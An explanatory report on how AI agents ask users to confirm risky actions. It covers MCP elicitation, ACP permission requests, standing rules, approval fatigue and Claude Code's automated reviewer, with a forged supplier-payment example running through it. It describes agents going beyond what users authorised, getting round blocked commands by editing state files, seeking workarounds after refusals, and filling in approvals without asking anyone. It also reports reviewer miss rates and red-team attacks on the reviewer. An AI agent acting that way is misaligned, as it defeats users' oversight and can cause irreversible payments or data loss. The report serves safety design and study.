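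The current rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) date from 28 July 2026. Every question includes a message to the user and uses either form mode or URL mode. In form mode, the server also sends a schema listing the fields the answer should contain. Each field must be text, a number, a yes-or-no value or a choice from a list, and no field can contain other fields. Any harness can turn such a schema into a simple form.

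The restriction rules out a table of past payments, so the comparison between Northfield's two accounts has to be in the message text. The links to the PDF and the email must also be left out, because servers should not put clickable addresses in a form. The harness can add those links, since the email came through the agent and the bank never had it.

In URL mode, the server sends a web address, and the user responds on the server's own page. Servers must use this mode for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets, because the harness can read whatever a user types into a form. "Yes, pay Northfield" is not a secret, so the server may use a form to collect it. If the bank also asks for the customer's passcode, it must use URL mode.

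URL mode can also give the bank better evidence that a person answered. With a form, the harness sends the answer, and nothing in the message proves that anyone saw the question. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, a developer using the official Ruby library registers a function to handle questions. That function could show a form or approve everything without asking anyone.

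A phisher can also use a prompt that contains a web address. The harness must therefore show the full address and get the user's consent before opening it, and must open it where neither the harness nor the model can read the page. The server must check that the person who opens the page is the user who started the task. Otherwise, an attacker could start connecting an outside account, send the link to another customer, and gain access to that customer's account.

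#### Changes since June 2025

The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced elicitation in its June version and added URL mode in November. At that time, a server could send its question as a separate request while the tool call was still running. The July 2026 version no longer allows this. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead answers the call with a result marked "input_required", which contains the question. The harness collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached.

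The change was mostly meant to help large services, which run many copies of the same server. Under the new design, any copy can handle any request without shared storage, according to the release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026). This also suits confirmations, because no connection has to stay open while a user spends two days trying to reach Northfield.

### The Northfield payment, message by message

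The agent proposes the transfer, and the harness sends it to the payment server as request 1. The server finds no earlier payment to the account and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Pay €4,870 to an account you have never paid? Your last six payments to Northfield Supplies went to the account ending 2048. This one would go to the account ending 7731. We have not checked who owns it, and we cannot recall the money.",
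          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "decision": {
                "type": "string",
                "title": "Your decision",
                "oneOf": [
                  { "const": "refuse_account", "title": "Don't pay this account" },
                  { "const": "refuse_invoice", "title": "Don't pay this invoice" },
                  { "const": "pay", "title": "Pay €4,870 to the account ending 7731" }
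                ]
              }
            },
            "required": ["decision"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8Qm4x7Kc"
  }
}
```

Most of this is the text on the screen and the three choices. The "requestState" at the end is a string that only the server can interpret. It holds whatever the server will need when the call comes back, and the harness must return it unchanged. (A real one would be much longer.)

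The harness displays the question and identifies the bank's server as the one asking. Suppose the user phones Northfield, learns that the new account is genuine, and chooses to pay. The harness sends the call again:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "payments.transfer",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Northfield Supplies",
      "account": "330041827731",
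      "amount": "4870.00",
      "currency": "EUR"
    },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_payment": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "decision": "pay" }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.8Qm4x7Kc"
  }
}
```

The example omits the version and capability details that every request must include. The server checks the string, makes the payment and returns a result marked "complete". The harness passes that result to the model, which continues the task.

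The two requests have different numbers because they are independent, and the server may have kept no record of the first. Anything that ties the approval to the original call has to be in the string or in the server's storage. The Model Context Protocol requires the server to protect the string against tampering if the string affects authorisation, but only recommends that it include a digest of the main arguments, the user's identity and a short expiry time. A server that omits the digest could accept this approval with a different account number in the arguments.

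Even a server that follows every recommendation can pay twice, because the string doesn't stop someone from sending the same approval again. A harness could do this by accident. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if the connection breaks before the result arrives, the harness has to resend the call as a new request, and by then the bank may already have paid. The payment server has to recognise the repeat itself, because safe repetition "is not directly enforced by MCP", according to US National Security Agency guidance quoted in TinyFish's *The Protocol Learned to Stop and Ask*.

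### What each answer tells the agent

The "action" in the answer can be "accept", "decline" or "cancel". These values describe what the user did with the form, which may differ from what they decided about the payment.

| What the user does | Action | Decision | What follows for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses to pay | accept | pay | The payment can go ahead |
| Chooses "Don't pay this account" | accept | refuse_account | It may ask about the old account |
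| Chooses "Don't pay this invoice" | accept | refuse_invoice | It should stop trying to pay |
| Presses "Decline" | decline | none | The user refused, for an unknown reason |
| Closes the window | cancel | none | The user has not decided, and it may ask later |

In two of the three "accept" rows, the user refused. A server that pays whenever the action is "accept" would send €4,870 to an account the user had rejected. Developers could easily make this mistake because in a simpler form, such as one asking for a username, "accept" does mean that the server can go ahead.

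The screen can also confuse users, because the harness must always offer ways to decline and cancel, so "Decline" could appear next to "Don't pay this invoice". The server could drop its own third option and treat "Decline" as a refusal of the whole invoice, as long as the message explains this.

A user who refuses one action still lets the agent pursue the goal, but a user who rules out an approach also refuses actions that the agent has not proposed yet. For example, "don't pay anything from this email" also rules out paying the second invoice attached to it, or using a script to make the payment without the payment tool.

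The model's only information about a refusal is the result that the server or harness sends it. "Payment failed" would be a poor message, because in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol looked for workarounds far more often after ordinary errors than after explicit refusals. The wording may not explain the whole gap, but it is easy to write "The user refused to pay this account. They have not refused to pay the invoice" instead.

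### Direct requests in the Agent Client Protocol

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) connects coding agents to developers' editors. Here "agent" means the program that runs the model and its tools, and the editor provides the user interface. The connection between them stays open, so the agent can send a question and wait for the reply without ending a call and repeating it.

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) adopted elicitation in July 2026 (Agent Client Protocol, *Elicitation is Stabilized*, 2026). It uses almost the same forms and the same three actions as MCP, but each request has an explicit scope. A question can belong to a session, to one tool call within a session, or to a request made outside any session, such as a login. The editor can use the scope to display a question beside the tool call it concerns.

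An agent can also pass on a question from an MCP server. The editor would then show the agent as the one asking, so the agent should name the bank in the message. Otherwise, the user might think the agent had checked the payment history itself.

ACP has a separate permission request for approvals. In the version 2 draft, published in July 2026, the agent sends a title and a list of options.

By November, the maintainers had not announced a final version in Agent Client Protocol's *Updates* (2026). Each option is one of four kinds: allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always.

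Under the draft rules in Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, any unclear response counts as a refusal. The agent must not go ahead if the user dismisses the prompt, and an answer that matches none of the options doesn't count as approval. The agent can attach a structured description of the operation, such as the exact command and the folder where it will run. The editor should describe the operation from that structure and present the title as the agent's own words, for the same reason that a card generated from the call is safer than the model's summary.

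"Reject always" is the option that comes closest to ruling out an approach, but it may cover less than the user expects. The agent decides whether the refusal applies to a tool, a command or a folder, and should state this in the option's name. For example, permanently rejecting the payment tool would not stop the agent from making a payment through a script. Some products don't offer the option. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *ACP*, a user complains that Cursor's command-line agent has only the other three kinds, so people must refuse an unwanted tool every time it comes up.

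### Web pages and agent frameworks

WebMCP is a proposal that would let web pages offer tools to an agent in the browser. Google announced a trial of it in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). A page already has buttons and a layout, so it could show the user a full payment screen with both account numbers in a table.

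The details of how web tools request confirmation are unsettled. An early draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* lets a tool request user interaction, such as a confirmation dialog, but has "TODO" in place of the steps the browser should follow. In June 2026, the group agreed to start with an "interactive" mode, in which the page itself gets the answer, and left form and URL modes for further discussion, according to the minutes in W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026).

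The agent may run in a browser on a remote server while the user follows along in a chat app, so a dialog on the page would appear where nobody is looking. An agent that controls the browser might also be able to click "Pay" itself, so the browser would need to prevent that.

Agent frameworks usually handle the question in the developer's own code, before the harness sends the call. LangChain's toolkit and Anthropic's agent software, for example, let a person approve, edit or reject a call. An edit signals to the agent that the goal was right but a detail was wrong. The harness should report the change to the model. Otherwise, if the person changed the destination of a payment from account 7731 to the old account, the model might tell the user that it paid account 7731.

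| Format | Who asks | Who displays the question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP elicitation | The service that offers the tool | The harness, or the service's own page in URL mode | Accept, decline or cancel, with any data the form requests |
| ACP permission request | The agent program | The editor | One of the listed options, or dismissal |
| WebMCP interactive mode (proposed) | The web page | The web page | Whatever the page offers |
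| Agent framework | The developer's code | The developer's code | Often approve, edit or reject |

An MCP form can let the user edit the account number in a prefilled text field. But if the user changes it, the repeated call contains the old account in its arguments and the new one in the answer, and the server has to decide which to pay. It is safer to end that call and have the harness send a new one with the corrected account.

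### Waiting for an answer

An MCP server uses almost no resources while the question is pending, because the first request is over and the server must not assume that another will come. The harness has to save the call, the question and the server's string. If it keeps them only in memory, a restart overnight loses the question. The payment is then not sent, but the user may believe it is being processed until Northfield sends a reminder.

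Rivet's *Approvals* describes an agent platform with an "ask" setting that durably saves each ACP permission request. The default setting approves every request automatically, so an approval screen won't stop any action unless the developer changes the default.

Neither protocol sets a deadline for the user's answer to these requests, so developers have to choose one. In MCP, they also have to consider how long the server's string stays valid. If the Northfield question is open until Friday but the string expires after ten minutes, an answer on Thursday will be too late, and the server will have to ask again. A payment server could instead keep the string valid until Friday and recheck the invoice and the account before paying.

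When the deadline passes without an answer, the harness can report "cancel", which covers a question that the user left without choosing, or it can choose not to repeat the call. The bank doesn't pay in either case. The harness should not report "decline", because nobody declined. It should tell the model that nobody answered and the invoice remains unpaid, so that the model doesn't report success or look for another way to pay.

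Answers can also arrive after the user has cancelled the task. Suppose the user cancels the bill-paying session on Thursday, then finds the old prompt on a phone on Friday and taps "Pay". When work is cancelled under the Agent Client Protocol, its pending permission requests count as not approved. Under the rules for elicitation, agents likewise should not restart cancelled work because of a late answer.

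URL mode involves a second wait, because "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may not have entered their passcode yet. In MCP, the harness checks by repeating the call, and the server either completes it or returns a request for more time or input. The Agent Client Protocol lets the agent send a notice when the user has finished. The notice might never arrive, so the editor should still offer buttons to retry or cancel.

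#### Asking someone else

The person who gave the instruction may not have authority to approve the payment. In a small company, an assistant might ask the agent to pay Northfield when only the finance manager can approve a new account. Forwarding the bank's URL to the manager should fail, even though the handover is legitimate, because the server must guard against phishing by checking that the same user started the task and completed the page.

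A form is easier to forward because the harness controls the screen, but the bank would receive the answer under the assistant's login and record the wrong person as the approver. A better design is for the payment server to save the transfer as pending and send its own request to the manager, who signs in separately. MCP has an optional extension for long-running tasks, in which the server returns a reference and the harness checks back later. This extension would suit a transfer that waits days for a manager. If the manager is on holiday, the request can go to a named deputy.

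### Questions that meet the standard and still fail

A valid message can be useless to the person who reads it. MCP would accept this as the whole question:

```json
{
  "mode": "form",
  "message": "Allow payments.transfer?",
  "requestedSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "approve": { "type": "boolean", "default": true }
    },
    "required": ["approve"]
  }
}
```

This is the generic permission dialog again, but slightly worse, because a harness that supports default values should fill them in, so the user may see a box that is already ticked. ACP's permission request also requires very little text. The title is compulsory, but the explanation and the structured description of the operation are optional. A harness can leave an approval box unticked and add the amount and account from the pending call, but the format doesn't require it to do either.

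A malicious payment server could show "Confirm your usual payment to Northfield" for a transfer to a thief, or ask for a password in a form despite the rule against it. It could also skip the question and misuse the call as soon as it arrives. Elicitation can protect a user from the agent's mistakes, but not from a malicious server. For an untrusted server, the harness has to hold the call and ask the user its own question before sending anything.

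If the harness asks the user to confirm the Northfield payment and the bank then asks too, the user gets two prompts for one decision. That is tolerable for a large payment to a new account, but not for every €12 subscription. A harness could leave routine payments to a trusted bank and ask only about facts the bank lacks, such as where the account number came from.

Some clients don't support elicitation, or support only one mode. An MCP client must declare what it supports with each request, and the server must not send a question the client can't handle. If the server can't send the confirmation question, it has to either run the payment unconfirmed or refuse it. For a high-stakes call it should refuse and explain why, perhaps directing the user to the bank's own app. It should not tell the model to ask the user in the chat and call the tool again with "confirmed: true", because the model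 would be supplying the approval and could fill in that value without asking anyone.

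## Standing rules, automated review and fewer questions

If a harness asks the user about every payment to Northfield, it asks six unnecessary questions before the one that matters. It can ask less often by letting one answer cover several calls, having the user set rules in advance, letting a model decide, or running calls where they can do no harm. Each option removes some chances for a person to notice a problem.

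### Approvals with limits

The simplest way to ask less is to let an answer last. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, for example, distinguish approving an action once from approving it for a session or longer, as Salerno and colleagues note. A session is a poor limit for payments, because the user can't know what the agent will want to pay before it ends. Limits on the payment itself work better. After the second payment to Northfield, the harness might offer this:

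> Pay Northfield without asking next time?
>
> This covers payments to the account ending 2048, up to €5,000 each and €10,000 a month, until 31 December. The assistant will ask about any other payment. You can cancel this in Settings.

Each limit catches a different mistake. Limiting payments to one account number blocks the forged invoice, which a limit on the name "Northfield Supplies" would let through. The limit on each payment catches a misplaced decimal point, and the monthly total stops an agent that keeps paying the same bill. The end date makes the user reconsider the arrangement.

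In return, the user no longer sees payments within the limits. If the agent paid a genuine €4,870 invoice twice in one month, the total would be €9,740 and nobody would be asked to confirm. The most the user could lose this way is €10,000 a month, so the limits should be as tight as ordinary business allows.

Conleash, the system proposed in *Options, Not Clicks*, takes this approach. According to Yan, it reuses an approval only within set boundaries on the tool and its arguments. Choosing those boundaries is the hard part. Yan also describes Janus, a 2026 system with an assistant that turns one decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. If an assistant generalised from two Northfield payments to "pay existing suppliers", the agent might pay the new account without asking. The user should therefore see the exact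 boundaries before agreeing.

Many people seem to want narrower permissions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what agents can do or access, and 22.4% liked the option of refusing blanket permission and being asked each time.

### An experiment with standing rules

A standing rule is a decision made in advance (allow, ask or never) that covers a class of future calls. In an August 2026 test, Yan found that people made worse decisions when setting these rules in advance than when deciding during a task, though they might be expected to decide better before they are busy.

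The experiment had 113 participants, all US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions in a day of email, a trip to the airport and some tasks afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three conditions:

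- *Every action*: the participant approved or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automated review*: a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- *Standing rules*: the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five required actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

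Yan fixed the model's decisions and the categories before the study, so mistakes by a live classifier could not affect the results.

| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant got a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
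| Average time, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions in all three conditions.

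Standing rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with asking every time. The adjusted time saving was only 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people set the rules only once.

#### Why the rules protected so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. "Ask" is less cautious than it sounds, because it only postpones the decision until the prompt appears. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

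For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no required ones, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was reasonable, since they couldn't know what would come up that day. In 56 cases, a participant got a prompt for an overreach action they had previously said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24 of them.

People with standing rules approved more of the overreach they saw, which is harder to explain. Participants who chose "never" for a category got no prompts for it, so the remaining prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. This explains at most part of the difference, because even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60.4% of the overreach still ran, compared with 40.3% when people decided on every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risks. The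 experiment can't test this, though people in all three conditions reported a strong sense of control, including those who blocked the least.

#### What the experiment implies for wording

Every prompt described the action in plain words, with its recipient, amount or data. Technical tool names appeared only behind a "more info" icon. These prompts were much better than "Allow the assistant to use payments.transfer?", but people still approved at least 40% of the overreach they saw.

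Specific wording is therefore not enough to make people refuse overreach. The experiment had no vague version for comparison, so it can't show how much specific wording helps. Some participants may also have understood the action and wanted it. For example, almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32.4% for people who decided on every action and 60.7% for those with standing rules.

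A line such as "Buy travel insurance for $12" is specific and accurate, but a busy user can't tell from it that the task never called for insurance. It would take another experiment to find out whether adding that fact would have changed people's answers.

#### Limits of the experiment

The agent was simulated and no real money or data was at stake, so participants had little reason to worry about a mistake. They also spent only about 11 minutes on the study, too little time to learn from a bad rule. With only four broad categories, some people may have chosen "ask" because neither "allow" nor "never" fit every case. Limits on recipients and amounts might have encouraged them to commit to "allow" or "never".

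Yan is the paper's only author, so judgements such as which actions counted as overreach depended heavily on one person, although Yan registered the main analysis in advance and shared the study materials. Yan first assigned people to the conditions at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules condition because that group was small. These extra participants don't seem to explain the result. In the 94 valid responses from the original recruitment, the gap between standing rules and deciding on every action was larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), but only 16 of those people had standing rules.

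### Control over rules in proposals and products

Users also need a way to change a rule that turns out badly. In July 2026, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users influence what an agent may do. They checked whether each system required little work from the user, defined rules precisely, and enforced them with ordinary code instead of a model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three.

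Twelve of the 21 proposals aimed to save users work. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, five predicted suitable rules from the task or its context, and one predicted them from earlier decisions. But only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Most of the proposals don't describe an option like the one in the Northfield offer to cancel in Settings.

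The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried were better at letting people change their minds, but often left them to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail freely.

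Some controls were also weaker than they looked. Claude's chatbot sometimes didn't ask even under "Needs approval", so users had no setting that made it always ask. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept access to a folder throughout a session, even if the user left and came back later. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that access within the app. Codex let users turn its automated reviewer on or off, but only for all tools at once.

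The researchers tested these products in May and June 2026 without access to the code. Companies have changed their products since.

### Sandboxes and undoing actions

A sandbox can keep an agent's actions from doing damage, which leaves the harness little reason to ask the user about them. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Blocking internet access stops an agent from leaking files but also from downloading libraries, so developers are tempted to make exceptions.

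Another approach is to let an action happen and reverse it if necessary. The test harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a command that the approver blocks and returns the reason to the agent. This could help with commands such as "python3 setup.py", where an approver can tell almost nothing about the effects from the text. Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, which would go ahead after a few seconds unless the user cancelled them. This saves a click, but it only protects users who are looking at the screen.

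Neither approach works for a payment that the bank can't recall, such as Northfield's.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic has published more data on approvals than any other company in this area. In March 2026 it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

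Many users had already stopped most of the prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, while another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

Experience seems to affect how people supervise agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may trust the agent more and supervise it by watching. But the software required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the difference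 may just reflect people learning where the settings were.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 were dangerous. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed, so they don't approve everything. People have more to judge in a plan than in a single command, but they may also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

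Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct evidence so far that people become worse at catching dangerous actions as prompts accumulate. But even early in the session, about 83% approved the command, so tiredness within a session can't be the main explanation. The testers may have brought habits from their own work, found the commands hard to read, or felt safe because nothing in the test environment belonged to them. The article also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt was timed randomly. If it wasn't, people who clicked through quickly may have reached more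 prompts.

### Learning from past answers

Some systems try to ask users fewer questions by predicting their answers. According to Salerno and colleagues, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), by Yuhao Wu and others, combines a person's earlier decisions with the context to predict their later choices about data.

Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks the developer before acting. Ordinary code enforces hard limits, such as never editing a certain folder, regardless of what the agent has learned. For other actions, a statistical model combines 13 facts into a score, including the size of the change, its security sensitivity and how often the developer has approved or denied similar changes. The score determines whether Hedwig runs the action silently, runs it and mentions it in a summary, or asks first.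 Hedwig updates the model after each decision, and the developer can revoke a learned preference for one type of change or part of the project.

The test of Hedwig was small and used invented developers. Shukla and colleagues gave it the decision history of either a cautious or a permissive person, then ran two programming tasks containing 11 changes. Another model judged that the cautious person would want to be asked about four of them. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in its instructions, asked about only two of the four. The judge found no changes that the permissive person would want to be asked about, but Hedwig asked four questions while Claude Code asked none. This suggests that Hedwig errs on the side of asking, but it doesn't show whether real developers would find its questions useful.

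Learning from approvals only makes sense if the approvals reflect what people want. Salerno and colleagues argue that approvals often reflect fatigue or a deadline. One of their interviewees worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests, and about a third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. A system that learned from those approvals would infer that such people wanted even fewer questions.

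In its test, Hedwig inferred from an approval rate of 90% or more that a developer preferred fewer check-ins. The average Claude Code user, with an approval rate of 97%, would qualify whether or not they had read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes and whether the changes pass later checks, which could help separate trust from habit. Refusals are probably a safer signal than approvals, because few people who want to get on with their work refuse a prompt absent-mindedly.

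### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated reviewer. Anthropic launched it as a preview in March 2026 and made it available to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It became the default on several plans in August and on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on three plans.

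The software decides in stages:

1. It runs calls that can't change anything, such as file searches, and calls that match the user's narrow "allow" rules. It ignores very broad rules, such as one that lets any Python program run.
2. It runs edits to files in the project folder, because developers can usually review and undo these with version control.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, which first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If this first check flags the call, the reviewer reasons about it at greater length before deciding.
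4. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps most prompt injections from reaching the reviewer. But it means the reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. For the Northfield transfer, it would see the request to pay the invoice and an account number that the user never mentioned. It would see much the same for the six genuine payments.

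#### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by the company's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the risky action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier code submission but has not agreed to overwrite its history.

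In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the action was. The agents' attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

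Part of the problem was that edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions, never reached the reviewer. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
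|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff calls (Anthropic, March) | not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach (Anthropic, March) | 17% | not measured |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% | not measured |
| 253 ambiguous actions (Ji and colleagues, April) | 81.0% | not given |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic, August) | 11% | not measured |

The rates differ mainly because the tests contain different actions. Ji and colleagues chose requests that would be hard to judge, so their 81.0% is not an estimate for everyday work. Anthropic's 17% comes from 52 cases that people had already identified as problems, so it is not an estimate for everyday work either, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a figure for production traffic. Anthropic has also improved the reviewer since April. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the reviewer and suggested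 changes, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also reports that, in an outside test by Trajectory Labs, auto mode stopped all 720 prompt injection attempts on each of three models. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

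### Which questions to remove

Anthropic's strongest argument for removing most prompts is its comparison of auto mode with human approval. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode in these sessions, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but auto mode did better in both comparisons.

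These comparisons are with ordinary permission prompts, but a harness could ask better questions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the fullest requests refused about three-quarters of the harmful actions, although they also had more reason to be alert. Nobody has made the comparison that matters for the Northfield payment, between an automated reviewer and a few well-written requests about high-stakes calls.

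The evidence of fatigue supports removing prompts, because a prompt doesn't protect users who don't read it. It also weakens the case for treating years of clicking "yes" as consent. A harness can stop asking about actions because they are harmless, without assuming that the user has agreed to more dangerous ones. It should widen a permission only when the user accepts stated limits, and it should rarely offer to do so, since a tired user could accept the offer without reading it too.

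When a reviewer finds a problem, it also has to either block the action or ask a person about it. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46.1% of them. Blocking every referred action would have stopped all seven, but also the three required actions that the model had referred. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets or code outside the organisation. The user has to leave the mode or run the command personally, which takes more thought than pressing "Allow". This is sensible for actions that are rarely legitimate, but payments to a supplier's new account often are legitimate, so a person needs to be asked a real question about them.

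Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. In the Northfield example, a limited approval after the second payment would cover the next four. The user would answer three questions about seven payments, the last of them about the new account.
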